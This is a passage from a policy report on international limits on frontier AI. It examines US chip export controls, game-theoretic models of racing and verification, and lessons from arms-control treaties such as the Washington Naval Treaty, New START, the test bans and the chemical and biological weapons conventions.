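| US export controls | The Commerce Department, when it investigates a suspected violation | The Commerce Department and the criminal courts | The Commerce Department, by forbidding foreign access |

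### Chip controls as a limit without consent

The United States uses the same body of law to restrain China's AI industry. Since October 2022, companies have needed an American licence to supply China with chips above certain performance levels or with the equipment to make them. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because the most advanced AI chips come mainly from TSMC in Taiwan. Washington could act on the suppliers without China's agreement or inspections of Chinese data centres.

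The controls limit China's access to chips but not what it may build with the chips it has. A developer with fewer or slower chips can still train a given model by taking longer, and can put more effort into making its algorithms efficient.

There is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. The UN panel's finding that China has a small share of AI supercomputing power also supports this, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because American companies have spent far more on data centres and would probably be ahead without any controls.

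The controls have not kept Chinese companies from building frontier models, however. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. The United States banned the H800 a year after those rules appeared, but Chinese companies had already bought large numbers of them. V3 competed with the best American models of its day, and training it took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, based on the size of the model and its training data. That is roughly a third of the EU's threshold.

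The export controls on chips also have gaps. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad, which the Commerce Department did not try to stop until this November. The controls give Chinese customers a strong reason to buy from Huawei, although restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how many good chips Huawei can produce.

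The chip controls have probably made Chinese frontier AI slower and more expensive to develop, but they have not capped its capabilities. Nobody can say with much confidence how large the effect has been, because researchers can't observe how Chinese companies would have fared with unlimited chips, and the rules have changed too often to allow a clean comparison.

Those changes are a problem in themselves. In April 2025 the administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and that summer it allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 for a 25% share. A share of the revenue would be no reason to relax a rule meant to keep AI below a dangerous level. China has reason to see the controls as a tool of competition, and it has responded with its own export restrictions on gallium,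 germanium and rare earths.

States that had agreed on a limit could use the same method against outsiders, by refusing to sell them chips. It would work much less well against the suppliers. The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan could in theory withhold what American developers need, but both rely on the United States for their defence.

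## Why has monitoring been easier to agree on than limits?

Monitoring has been easier to agree on than limits in large part because governments risk more by accepting a limit than by sharing information. Rivalry, doubts about the danger, the difficulty of defining capability, commercial interests, poorer countries' demand for access and the way summits draft their texts may also have contributed.

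### A limit between two countries

Suppose two equally advanced countries must each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race ahead. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for them.

| | Country B restrains | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Country A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

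Countries A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer joint restraint to a race, but each scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing instead of 1. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2, when joint restraint would have given each 3.

Now suppose the countries agree to restrain themselves, and each has a probability p of catching the other if it cheats. If one catches the other, the agreement collapses and both race. A cheat therefore scores 4 with probability 1 − p and 2 with probability p, so restraint pays only when

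3 ≥ 4(1 − p) + 2p,

which simplifies to p ≥ 1/2. An even chance of detection would be enough.

That sounds achievable, but the required p depends heavily on the prize for racing alone. If that prize were 10 instead of 4, p would have to be at least 7/8. A government that expects the winner of an AI race to dominate the world would want to be almost certain of catching a cheat.

An agreement to share information needs no such assurance, because both countries continue building. If A reports its accidents and B conceals its own, A gets nothing in return, but it has not fallen behind by holding back development. It can also stop reporting, or report only what it doesn't mind B knowing. This makes such agreements easy to sign, but it also lets countries withhold the most important information.

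Some monitoring would be harder for states to accept. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs to each other without capping them. He thinks they might accept this if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leading country that did expect this would have little reason to warn its rival and might refuse even monitoring.

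### What the scores leave out

The calculation assumes that a country catches a cheat early enough to deny it any advantage. Daley points out that detection comes too late to serve as a warning if the cheat has already trained and copied the forbidden model. Gan (2026) uses a formal model of an AI pause in *Agreements Have a Clock* and finds that the time available for a response shrinks as the countries accumulate computing power.

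The calculation also assumes that the other country responds to the violations it detects. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. In this example, a country that responded to only half the violations it detected would barely deter cheating, even if it detected every one.

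The scores also rest on a more fundamental assumption about how dangerous each government thinks AI is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard that both suffer if either loses control of a superintelligent system. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and varies how bad each government thinks the catastrophe would be. If they expect little harm, both race. If they expect enough harm, both pause in their own interest. Between these levels, in some cases both would prefer a joint pause but each fears that the other will race, and in others the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it.

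Suppose, in the two-player example, that the fear of disaster lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 2.5. A country now prefers to restrain itself if it expects the other to do so, because mutual restraint scores 3. If it expects the other to race, it will still race too. Neither country is still tempted to exploit the other's restraint, but each needs a reason to believe that the other feels the same way.

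### Disagreement about the danger and fear of falling behind

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, which would make a joint pause more likely. Their evidence includes polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the institute, which has called for a prohibition. A bigger problem is that much of this evidence is about what researchers and the public believe, while the model depends on what governments believe.

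At Bletchley Park, 28 governments accepted that AI might cause catastrophic harm but agreed to no limits on it. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown. Forlini (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that Trump replied that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told her that the two countries had not even agreed on which models to test, or how. Disagreement about the danger is therefore an obstacle to limits, but the Bletchley declaration shows that acknowledging the danger is not enough. A government also has to think that the danger outweighs what it would lose by accepting a limit.

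Rivalry increases that loss. Baker and colleagues observe that lawmakers in both the United States and China appear to have retreated from stricter proposals because each country fears falling behind the other. Critics on each side suspect that a limit would favour the other. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind, and would cheat while the United States complied. A University of Hong Kong professor quoted by Forlini saw Amodei's call for a "speed limit" as an attempt to preserve a vanishing American lead.

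Both suspicions could be justified, depending on the limit. A cap set well above the present frontier would give the side that is behind time to catch up, while an immediate freeze would preserve the leading side's advantage. Any level negotiators chose would favour one side or the other.

But rivals have limited their weapons before, and a War on the Rocks analysis of past arms control found that agreements are possible even when relations are tense. Rivalry alone cannot explain why rivals who could both gain from a limit so often fail to agree on one.

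### Inspections and secrets

Arms races are expensive, and two states could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to have one. Fear of secret cheating seems to prevent such agreements. A state could remove that fear by admitting inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in their influential paper *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse because inspectors would also learn things that could help an enemy.

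In their basic model, one state might arm, and the other can monitor it and respond by arming or attacking. Any agreement has to meet two conditions:

- Inspectors must see enough to make cheating unattractive, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.
- They must not see so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement, which is the security requirement.

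If deterring cheating requires more openness than the arming state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

In the model, if inspections exposed nothing useful to an enemy, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. In the two-player example, the inspected state could open itself up until p was as high as necessary without weakening its security. The danger of exposing secrets can keep p too low.

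States can avoid this danger if their own spies and satellites are good enough to check compliance without inspections. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not military aircraft, which were much harder to tell from civilian ones. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspections were necessary, and they threatened the regime. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could hardly investigate the weapons without learning about his security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even though it had suspended the programmes by 1996, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

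### How well the theory fits AI

Data centres fit this theory well. They are large and use a lot of power, so a rival can find many of them from outside, but it can't easily tell what the chips are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China could each miss an important advance by the other or mistake ordinary work for a threat. A cap on training compute would therefore probably need the cooperation of the country under inspection.

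That cooperation could expose more than the size of a training run. Daley notes that the same cluster of chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and military programmes. An inspector checking a training run might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the parameters it acquires in training, has the model, so one leak could give a rival the capability that the agreement was meant to limit. Missiles do not create this problem, because an inspector who examines one may learn how to defend against it but cannot take it away.

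But inspectors could enforce some rules without access to a model's weights. For a compute cap, they would mainly have to verify how many operations the chips had performed and for what purpose. They could test a model's abilities by sending it questions while its owner kept the weights, if they could confirm it was the right model. The conflict between transparency and security is therefore likely to be worst for rules about a model's internal design, training data or training methods.

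Governments could also reduce the conflict. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that would report only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust it, though, and American intelligence reportedly penetrated the UN's inspection teams in Iraq. Baker and colleagues describe devices that might confirm compliance while keeping models and data confidential, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of them.

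Better technology will not necessarily make monitoring easier to agree on. Daley argues that AI could infer a laboratory's development schedule from records that look harmless, especially if they are combined with satellite images, hiring data and power use. A country would also have to consider what future systems might extract from any records its rival kept. It might therefore disclose less, which would leave more doubt about its compliance and lead its rival to demand more access.

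The theory explains the difficulty of verifying a future limit more convincingly than it explains the agreements signed since 2023. No government is publicly known to have offered a cap and then withdrawn it because inspections would be too intrusive. The Trump administration objected to international controls in principle, before anyone had begun to negotiate inspections. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* says that in arms control generally, both sides have to be open to an agreement before they can usefully discuss how to enforce it. The verification problem may still have discouraged governments indirectly, since they have less reason to consider a limit they think nobody could check.

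### Definitions, commercial interests, access and consensus

The difficulty of defining capability is a weaker explanation for why monitoring has so far been easier to agree on. The EU and California avoided the problem by using compute thresholds, and no international negotiations are publicly known to have failed because governments could not agree on a definition. The problem would become serious if governments tried to negotiate a cap. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors could perfectly verify compliance with a technical rule that measures the wrong thing, leaving the danger unaddressed.

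Commercial interests have had some influence. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI. Baker and colleagues cite reporting that technology lobbyists dissuaded the US Congress from regulating by arguing that strict rules would give America's advantage to China. The lobbyists used the fear of China to serve the companies' commercial interests, so the two motives are hard to separate in that case.

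However, the companies have not always opposed limits. According to Axios, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow development, and OpenAI helped shape its wording. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the proposed requirements, so commercial interest may sometimes favour regulation. The companies' support has not persuaded Washington or Beijing.

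Poorer countries are concerned instead about access to technology. Pakistan told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", Roytburg reports. Such concerns help explain why the New Delhi declaration and the UN discussions emphasise access and skills. But they can't explain why the United States and China haven't agreed on a limit, since the two don't need Pakistan's consent to restrain each other.

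Governments also draft summit declarations by consensus, which lets reluctant governments weaken the wording. *Information and International Agreements* (2010) notes that cautious states often negotiate "shallow" agreements that largely preserve the status quo. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that states often comply with treaties because they chose the terms. High compliance with an AI declaration would therefore be weak evidence that it had changed anyone's behaviour.

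The need for consensus among dozens of countries may have weakened the summit declarations, but the US-China talks did not produce a limit either, even though only two governments had to agree on the text. In September 2026, the two governments promised only a dialogue and an incident channel.

### Ozone, climate and the case for science first

Many supporters of monitoring see it as a necessary first step, because countries are unlikely to accept restrictions until they share an understanding of the danger and a way to measure it. Daley cites an international group of experts who spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test-ban treaty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that AI developers could first let others verify their compliance with informal norms,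 and that this practice could grow into a formal agreement. Critics fear that governments will instead use research and dialogue to put off restrictions indefinitely.

The ozone agreements partly support the first view. Governments began with the Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework without specific limits that GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* likens to an "empty shell". Two years later, they added the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Every country has since ratified the protocol, according to the International Science Council's *Happy birthday to the Montreal Protocol*. IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* reports that the ozone layer should recover by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world.

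But governments agreed to limits before the science was certain. IDOS's *World Ozone Day* notes that scientists in the 1980s had not settled whether some of the chemicals caused ozone loss. Manufacturers had used such doubts to argue for delay. Du Pont, a leading producer, said in 1975 that it would stop making the chemicals only if a worldwide scientific consensus emerged and regulators acted, according to *Lessons from Ozone* (2026). If governments had accepted that condition, research would have become a reason to postpone limits.

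Climate change is the less encouraging case. Governments again started with a framework convention, in 1992, and then agreed on binding emission limits for developed countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The United States never ratified the protocol. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target, and the American withdrawal from it took effect in January 2026, according to Zaelke's *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*. After more than thirty years of shared science and reporting, not all of the largest emitters have accepted binding limits.

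Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes the difference between American policy on the Montreal Protocol and on Kyoto to their perceived costs and benefits. He recounts that the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously, but a later president opposed Kyoto on the grounds that it would seriously harm the economy, and cited a 95–0 Senate vote to support his position. According to Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Britain was more reluctant than the United States to limit ozone-depleting chemicals but actively supported limits on greenhouse gases.

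The ozone negotiators also had cheaper ways to win support. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* points out that substitutes for the chemicals were available or likely, and that wealthy countries could afford to help poorer ones avoid developing industries that depended on them. Daniel Magraw objected that Sunstein's comparison of ozone depletion and climate change played down important differences between them. Comparisons with AI call for the same caution, since neither ozone-depleting chemicals nor greenhouse gases could give a country a decisive military advantage.

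Frontier AI has few major producers, as in the ozone case. But it is closer to climate change in that nobody has a substitute that offers the benefits of a more capable model without its dangers, and in that a cap would burden the United States and China, whose consent matters most, more than other countries. Better evidence alone is therefore unlikely to produce a limit.

Since 2023, the Seoul ministers' plan for danger thresholds has lapsed while research and dialogue have continued, which gives the critics some support. But monitoring may not have caused the delay, because governments that did not want a limit would probably have found another reason to avoid one.

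A serious enough shock might change governments' minds. Baker and colleagues point to the rapid cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was much less serious, and the United States and China agreed on an incident channel two months later. After a worse incident, existing monitoring would help governments understand what had happened. They could act faster still if they had already agreed which findings would trigger which restrictions, but neither the summit declarations nor the US-China texts include such a clause.

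## What do arms-control treaties show?

Rival states have limited their weapons by treaty many times in the past century. Some treaties relied on regular inspections and others on little more than trust, and they ended in very different ways. They are the best available evidence on whether states that fear each other can keep to agreed limits, although AI differs from battleships and warheads in ways that weaken the comparison.

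### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total tonnage of each country's battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the five countries could not start building one for ten years. They scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships.

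The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 provided for no inspections. Each navy had to tell the others the dimensions of its replacement ships, and they could compare these with what their attachés and spies saw. A battleship took years to build in a known shipyard, so a country could hardly add one in secret. Understating a ship's weight was much easier, and Japan and Italy both built cruisers well above the treaty's 10,000-ton limit.

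Competition also moved to ships that the treaty left uncapped. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and the main navies were soon building cruisers of the maximum size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, covered more types of ship but also had more exceptions and escape clauses, according to the website Arms Control Wonk (2012). Aircraft were also making battleships less important. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* notes that the battleships regulated by the first treaty became the main targets of Japanese aircraft when the Pacific war began.

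The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States. It partly offset this disadvantage by forbidding new fortifications on many Pacific islands. According to an assessment quoted by Arms Control Wonk, that ban made American operations in the western Pacific extremely difficult and left Japan in control of East Asian waters. Japan's naval leaders still resented the restrictions. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. A year later, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

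### New START

The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their long-range nuclear weapons in 1972 without inspections, because the Soviet government feared espionage. Each side watched the other's missiles by satellite. Verification later became stricter, as Baker (2023) describes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The two countries accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and of long-range ones in 1991. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, simplified the system.

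New START capped only what inspectors could count. The United States and Russia could each have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, meaning warheads that were ready to use, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could have 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in service. A bomber counted as one warhead, though it could carry many more. The treaty didn't cap warheads in storage, so both countries kept thousands.

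Under New START, the United States and Russia regularly exchanged data on the number, type and location of their missiles and bombers, and each could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. To check a missile, inspectors chose one at a base, and the hosts opened its front end, keeping the warheads covered. The inspectors counted the shapes under the covers without seeing the warheads' design. They visited only declared sites, so each side relied on satellites and spies to find secret bases.

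Both countries met the caps by the deadline in 2018, and together they carried out more than 300 inspections. The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, though he promised to respect the caps. The United States stopped sharing most of its own data in response. The State Department later reported that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead cap in 2024, but the department could no longer be sure.

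The United States and Russia used New START's only permitted extension in 2021, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the caps for another year if the United States did the same, but the two countries never formally agreed to this. In a podcast recorded that week, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By late September, talks on a replacement had still not begun, and the Kremlin complained that they were overdue (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

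Even in nuclear arms control, where limits have the longest history, the leading powers now agree on little more than talking. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps towards limits. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the statement also set no timetable, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply. The United States and China had made a similar promise on AI two months earlier.

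Trump wants China to join any new treaty. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept a limit because its arsenal is smaller. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have over 5,000. Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, China asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do for me."

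### Nuclear test bans

The first nuclear test ban covered almost exactly the tests that its original parties could detect. By 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could all detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but an underground test could look like an earthquake. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the three governments therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. The treaty has no inspections, and each party relies on its own sensors.

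The parties to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear tests except those underground, have mostly kept it. Some underground tests leaked radioactive material across borders, which the treaty forbids, and the evidence is mixed on whether someone carried out a secret test over the ocean in 1979. Radioactive fallout declined sharply. But the treaty barely slowed weapons development, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after signing it than before.

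In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the closest of these agreements to a compute threshold because it set a limit on a continuous scale. It also shows that such a limit can cause trouble even when nobody exceeds it.

Seismologists estimated the power of a distant explosion from the size of its shock waves. The same explosion produces stronger waves in some kinds of rock than in others. By later estimates, a test at the main Soviet site registered about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitudes higher than an equally powerful one in Nevada. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so an analyst who ignored the difference would estimate more than double the true power. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists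 thought the American estimates were too high.

The two governments settled the argument by measuring explosions at each other's test sites. In 1988 each sent a team to record one with instruments close to the bomb. They then agreed on a protocol for on-site measurements, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990, sixteen years after they had signed it. By then the Soviet Union had already carried out its last test. A compute cap would also need an agreed method of measurement, since two countries that counted operations differently could each honestly believe that the other was cheating.

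The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions but is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, are not currently parties. The organisation set up to verify it has nevertheless built a network of about 300 stations that monitor the ground, sea and air for shock waves and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's tests. Baker puts the cost of verification at roughly $100 million in 2020.

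The network can run before the treaty enters into force because countries can host sensors on their own territory. Inspectors, however, have no right to visit a suspicious site until it does, and even then 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve. Inspections matter for very small explosions, which are hard to identify from afar. The United States has accused China of resuming nuclear testing, and the Arms Control Association reports that officials from the two countries have met quietly this year to discuss it.

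Only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, so the world has something close to a test ban in practice. Monitoring probably helps, because governments know that others would notice a large test. But after thirty years of excellent monitoring, some governments still have not accepted a binding limit.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of violating it may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

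The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it. From the early 1970s it expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that was disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders argued for years about whether this was true.

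Western governments learned the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Inspections might have exposed it earlier, since American and British experts who visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine research. But the experts knew where to look because of the defector.

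Governments spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biological defence laboratories. The convention is still in force. Its parties are supposed to submit yearly reports on their relevant laboratories, but many do not.

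Frontier AI resembles biology in that ordinary and forbidden work use much the same equipment. A fermenter, for example, can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. The Soviet case suggests that if states banned AI above a certain ability but relied only on their own reports to check compliance, honest states would be exposed for a long time.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 faced a similar problem and solved more of it. The convention bans chemical weapons and requires parties to destroy those they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, also inspects ordinary chemical plants under the convention.

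The convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists. Those on the first, such as sarin, have almost no use except as weapons, and parties may make only small amounts for research and protection. The third includes phosgene, a poison gas from the First World War that manufacturers now use in large quantities to make plastics. Companies declare what they produce above set amounts, and inspectors visit some plants to check. Any toxic chemical, listed or not, counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose.

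By July 2023, parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons, more than 72,000 tonnes, although the United States and Russia finished years late. Undeclared weapons have been harder to eliminate. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a large stockpile, but investigators from the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, concluded that its air force later used sarin and chlorine. Other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, six months after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile.

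Any party can also demand a stronger measure, a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country at short notice, but Baker and colleagues note that none has taken place. Governments may fear that an inspection that finds nothing will clear a guilty state, or that the accused state will demand one in return. A right to inspect suspicious data centres could go unused for the same reasons.

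### The Open Skies Treaty

Monitoring without a limit has a mixed record too. Under the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, members could fly unarmed planes over one another's entire territory with 72 hours' notice and photograph what they liked. The cameras had to meet agreed standards, and every member could obtain the pictures. The treaty did not restrict any weapon. It was meant to reassure governments that nobody was preparing a surprise attack, and it gave smaller countries without satellites images they could trust.

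Members of the Open Skies Treaty carried out more than 1,500 flights. Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic Sea, and near the border with Georgia. The United States withdrew in November 2020, citing Russian violations, and Russia left a year later. The treaty remains in force among the other members, but it no longer covers the two countries whose forces mattered most.

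A government can leave a monitoring agreement without losing much. The United States lost very little when it withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, because it had its own satellites. An AI incident-reporting channel or testing exchange could end just as easily if one side came to think the other was learning more from it.

### Why some limits lasted

| Treaty | What it limited | How parties checked | Record | Status in December 2026 |
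|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Tonnage and size of large warships | Exchange of data on new ships | Battleship caps mostly kept, some oversized cruisers | Lapsed in 1936 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests except underground | Each party's own sensors | Mostly kept | In force |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | Huge secret Soviet programme | In force |
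| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Seismic sensors, later measurements on site | Probably kept, despite accusations | In force |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Nothing | Observation flights | Disputes over restricted areas | In force without the US and Russia |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Declarations and inspections of industry | Declared weapons gone, some secret use | In force |
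| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Global sensor network | Open testing very rare | Not in force |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed warheads and their launchers | Data exchange and inspections | Kept while inspections continued, then uncertain | Expired in February 2026 |

A treaty's survival is weak evidence of whether states obey it. The Biological Weapons Convention outlasted the Soviet Union, its worst violator, while New START expired after more than a decade in which both sides had largely complied. Good inspections make cheating harder, but they cannot make a government want the treaty. Baker finds that the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control have had no known major failures. Yet two of the three missile treaties with extensive inspections, the 1987 INF Treaty and New START, ended amid bad relations between the parties. The United States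 concluded that Russia had tested a missile banned by the INF Treaty and withdrew in 2019 after years of complaints achieved nothing.

That case also shows how few options a state has once it catches a violator. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that states usually enforce arms control by reciprocity, since no higher authority can compel them. If one side cheats, the other stops complying too. This deters a state that values the other's restraint, but not one that expects to do better in an open race, as Japan seems to have expected in 1934.

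Some limits lasted because countries gave up little by accepting them. The nuclear powers stopped testing in the atmosphere when they could still test underground, and President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons before the 1972 convention banning them, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons. The most extreme case is the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which required the United States and Russia to reduce their deployed warheads but had no verification provisions of its own. According to Baker, American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently check Russian compliance without an earlier treaty's inspections, but that Russia would probably comply anyway because it could not afford a larger arsenal.

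By that standard, a strict cap on frontier AI would be unusually difficult, because both leading countries expect great military and economic benefits from more capable models. A cap that left them an easy substitute would be more acceptable but would achieve less. For example, if a treaty limited training compute but not research on algorithms, companies could shift their efforts to algorithms, much as navies built cruisers when treaties limited battleships.

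Countries outside a treaty can also weaken its limits. The United States objected to the 1987 missile treaty mainly because of Russia, but China had also been free to build the same missiles in large numbers. Trump then wanted a different successor to New START because China's arsenal was growing. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have the advantage of starting with the two countries that matter most, but it would come under similar pressure if a third country caught up.

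Arms-control treaties offer less guidance on how a limit should end. Finke examined several of the treaties described here, along with environmental agreements, and found none that set out specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover how a single state can leave. Supporters of a cap on AI usually expect to raise or remove it once researchers know how to build more capable systems safely, so they would need a clause with few precedents.

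Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, which gave the other navies time to prepare. Finke suggests requiring four months' notice before a state leaves an AI agreement, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. Four months would be enough only if the state had not already built its chips and data centres while it was a member.

Negotiators abandoned many proposals that looked unworkable, so these treaties are not a random sample. States may find a limit on AI harder to keep than this history suggests.

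### Can inspectors count software?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a position paper by Fujimoto and Benz (2026), defends nuclear arms control as the best precedent because it has the longest record of hostile powers building ways to check on each other. But it lists three differences: AI is digital, private companies lead its development, and it is changing much faster than nuclear weapons did.

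Software is the most obvious difficulty. A missile is a large object in one place, but a model is easy to copy, so inspectors could count every copy they found and still not know how many existed. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with a device that inspectors used under the 1987 missile treaty, which measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show whether a model is dangerous, and methods for examining a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute.

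Supporters of a limit reply that inspectors could count chips instead. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model treaty against superintelligence, would require monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At their full rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need roughly twenty years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To train a frontier model on unmonitored clusters of that size, a country would have to link a very large number of them.

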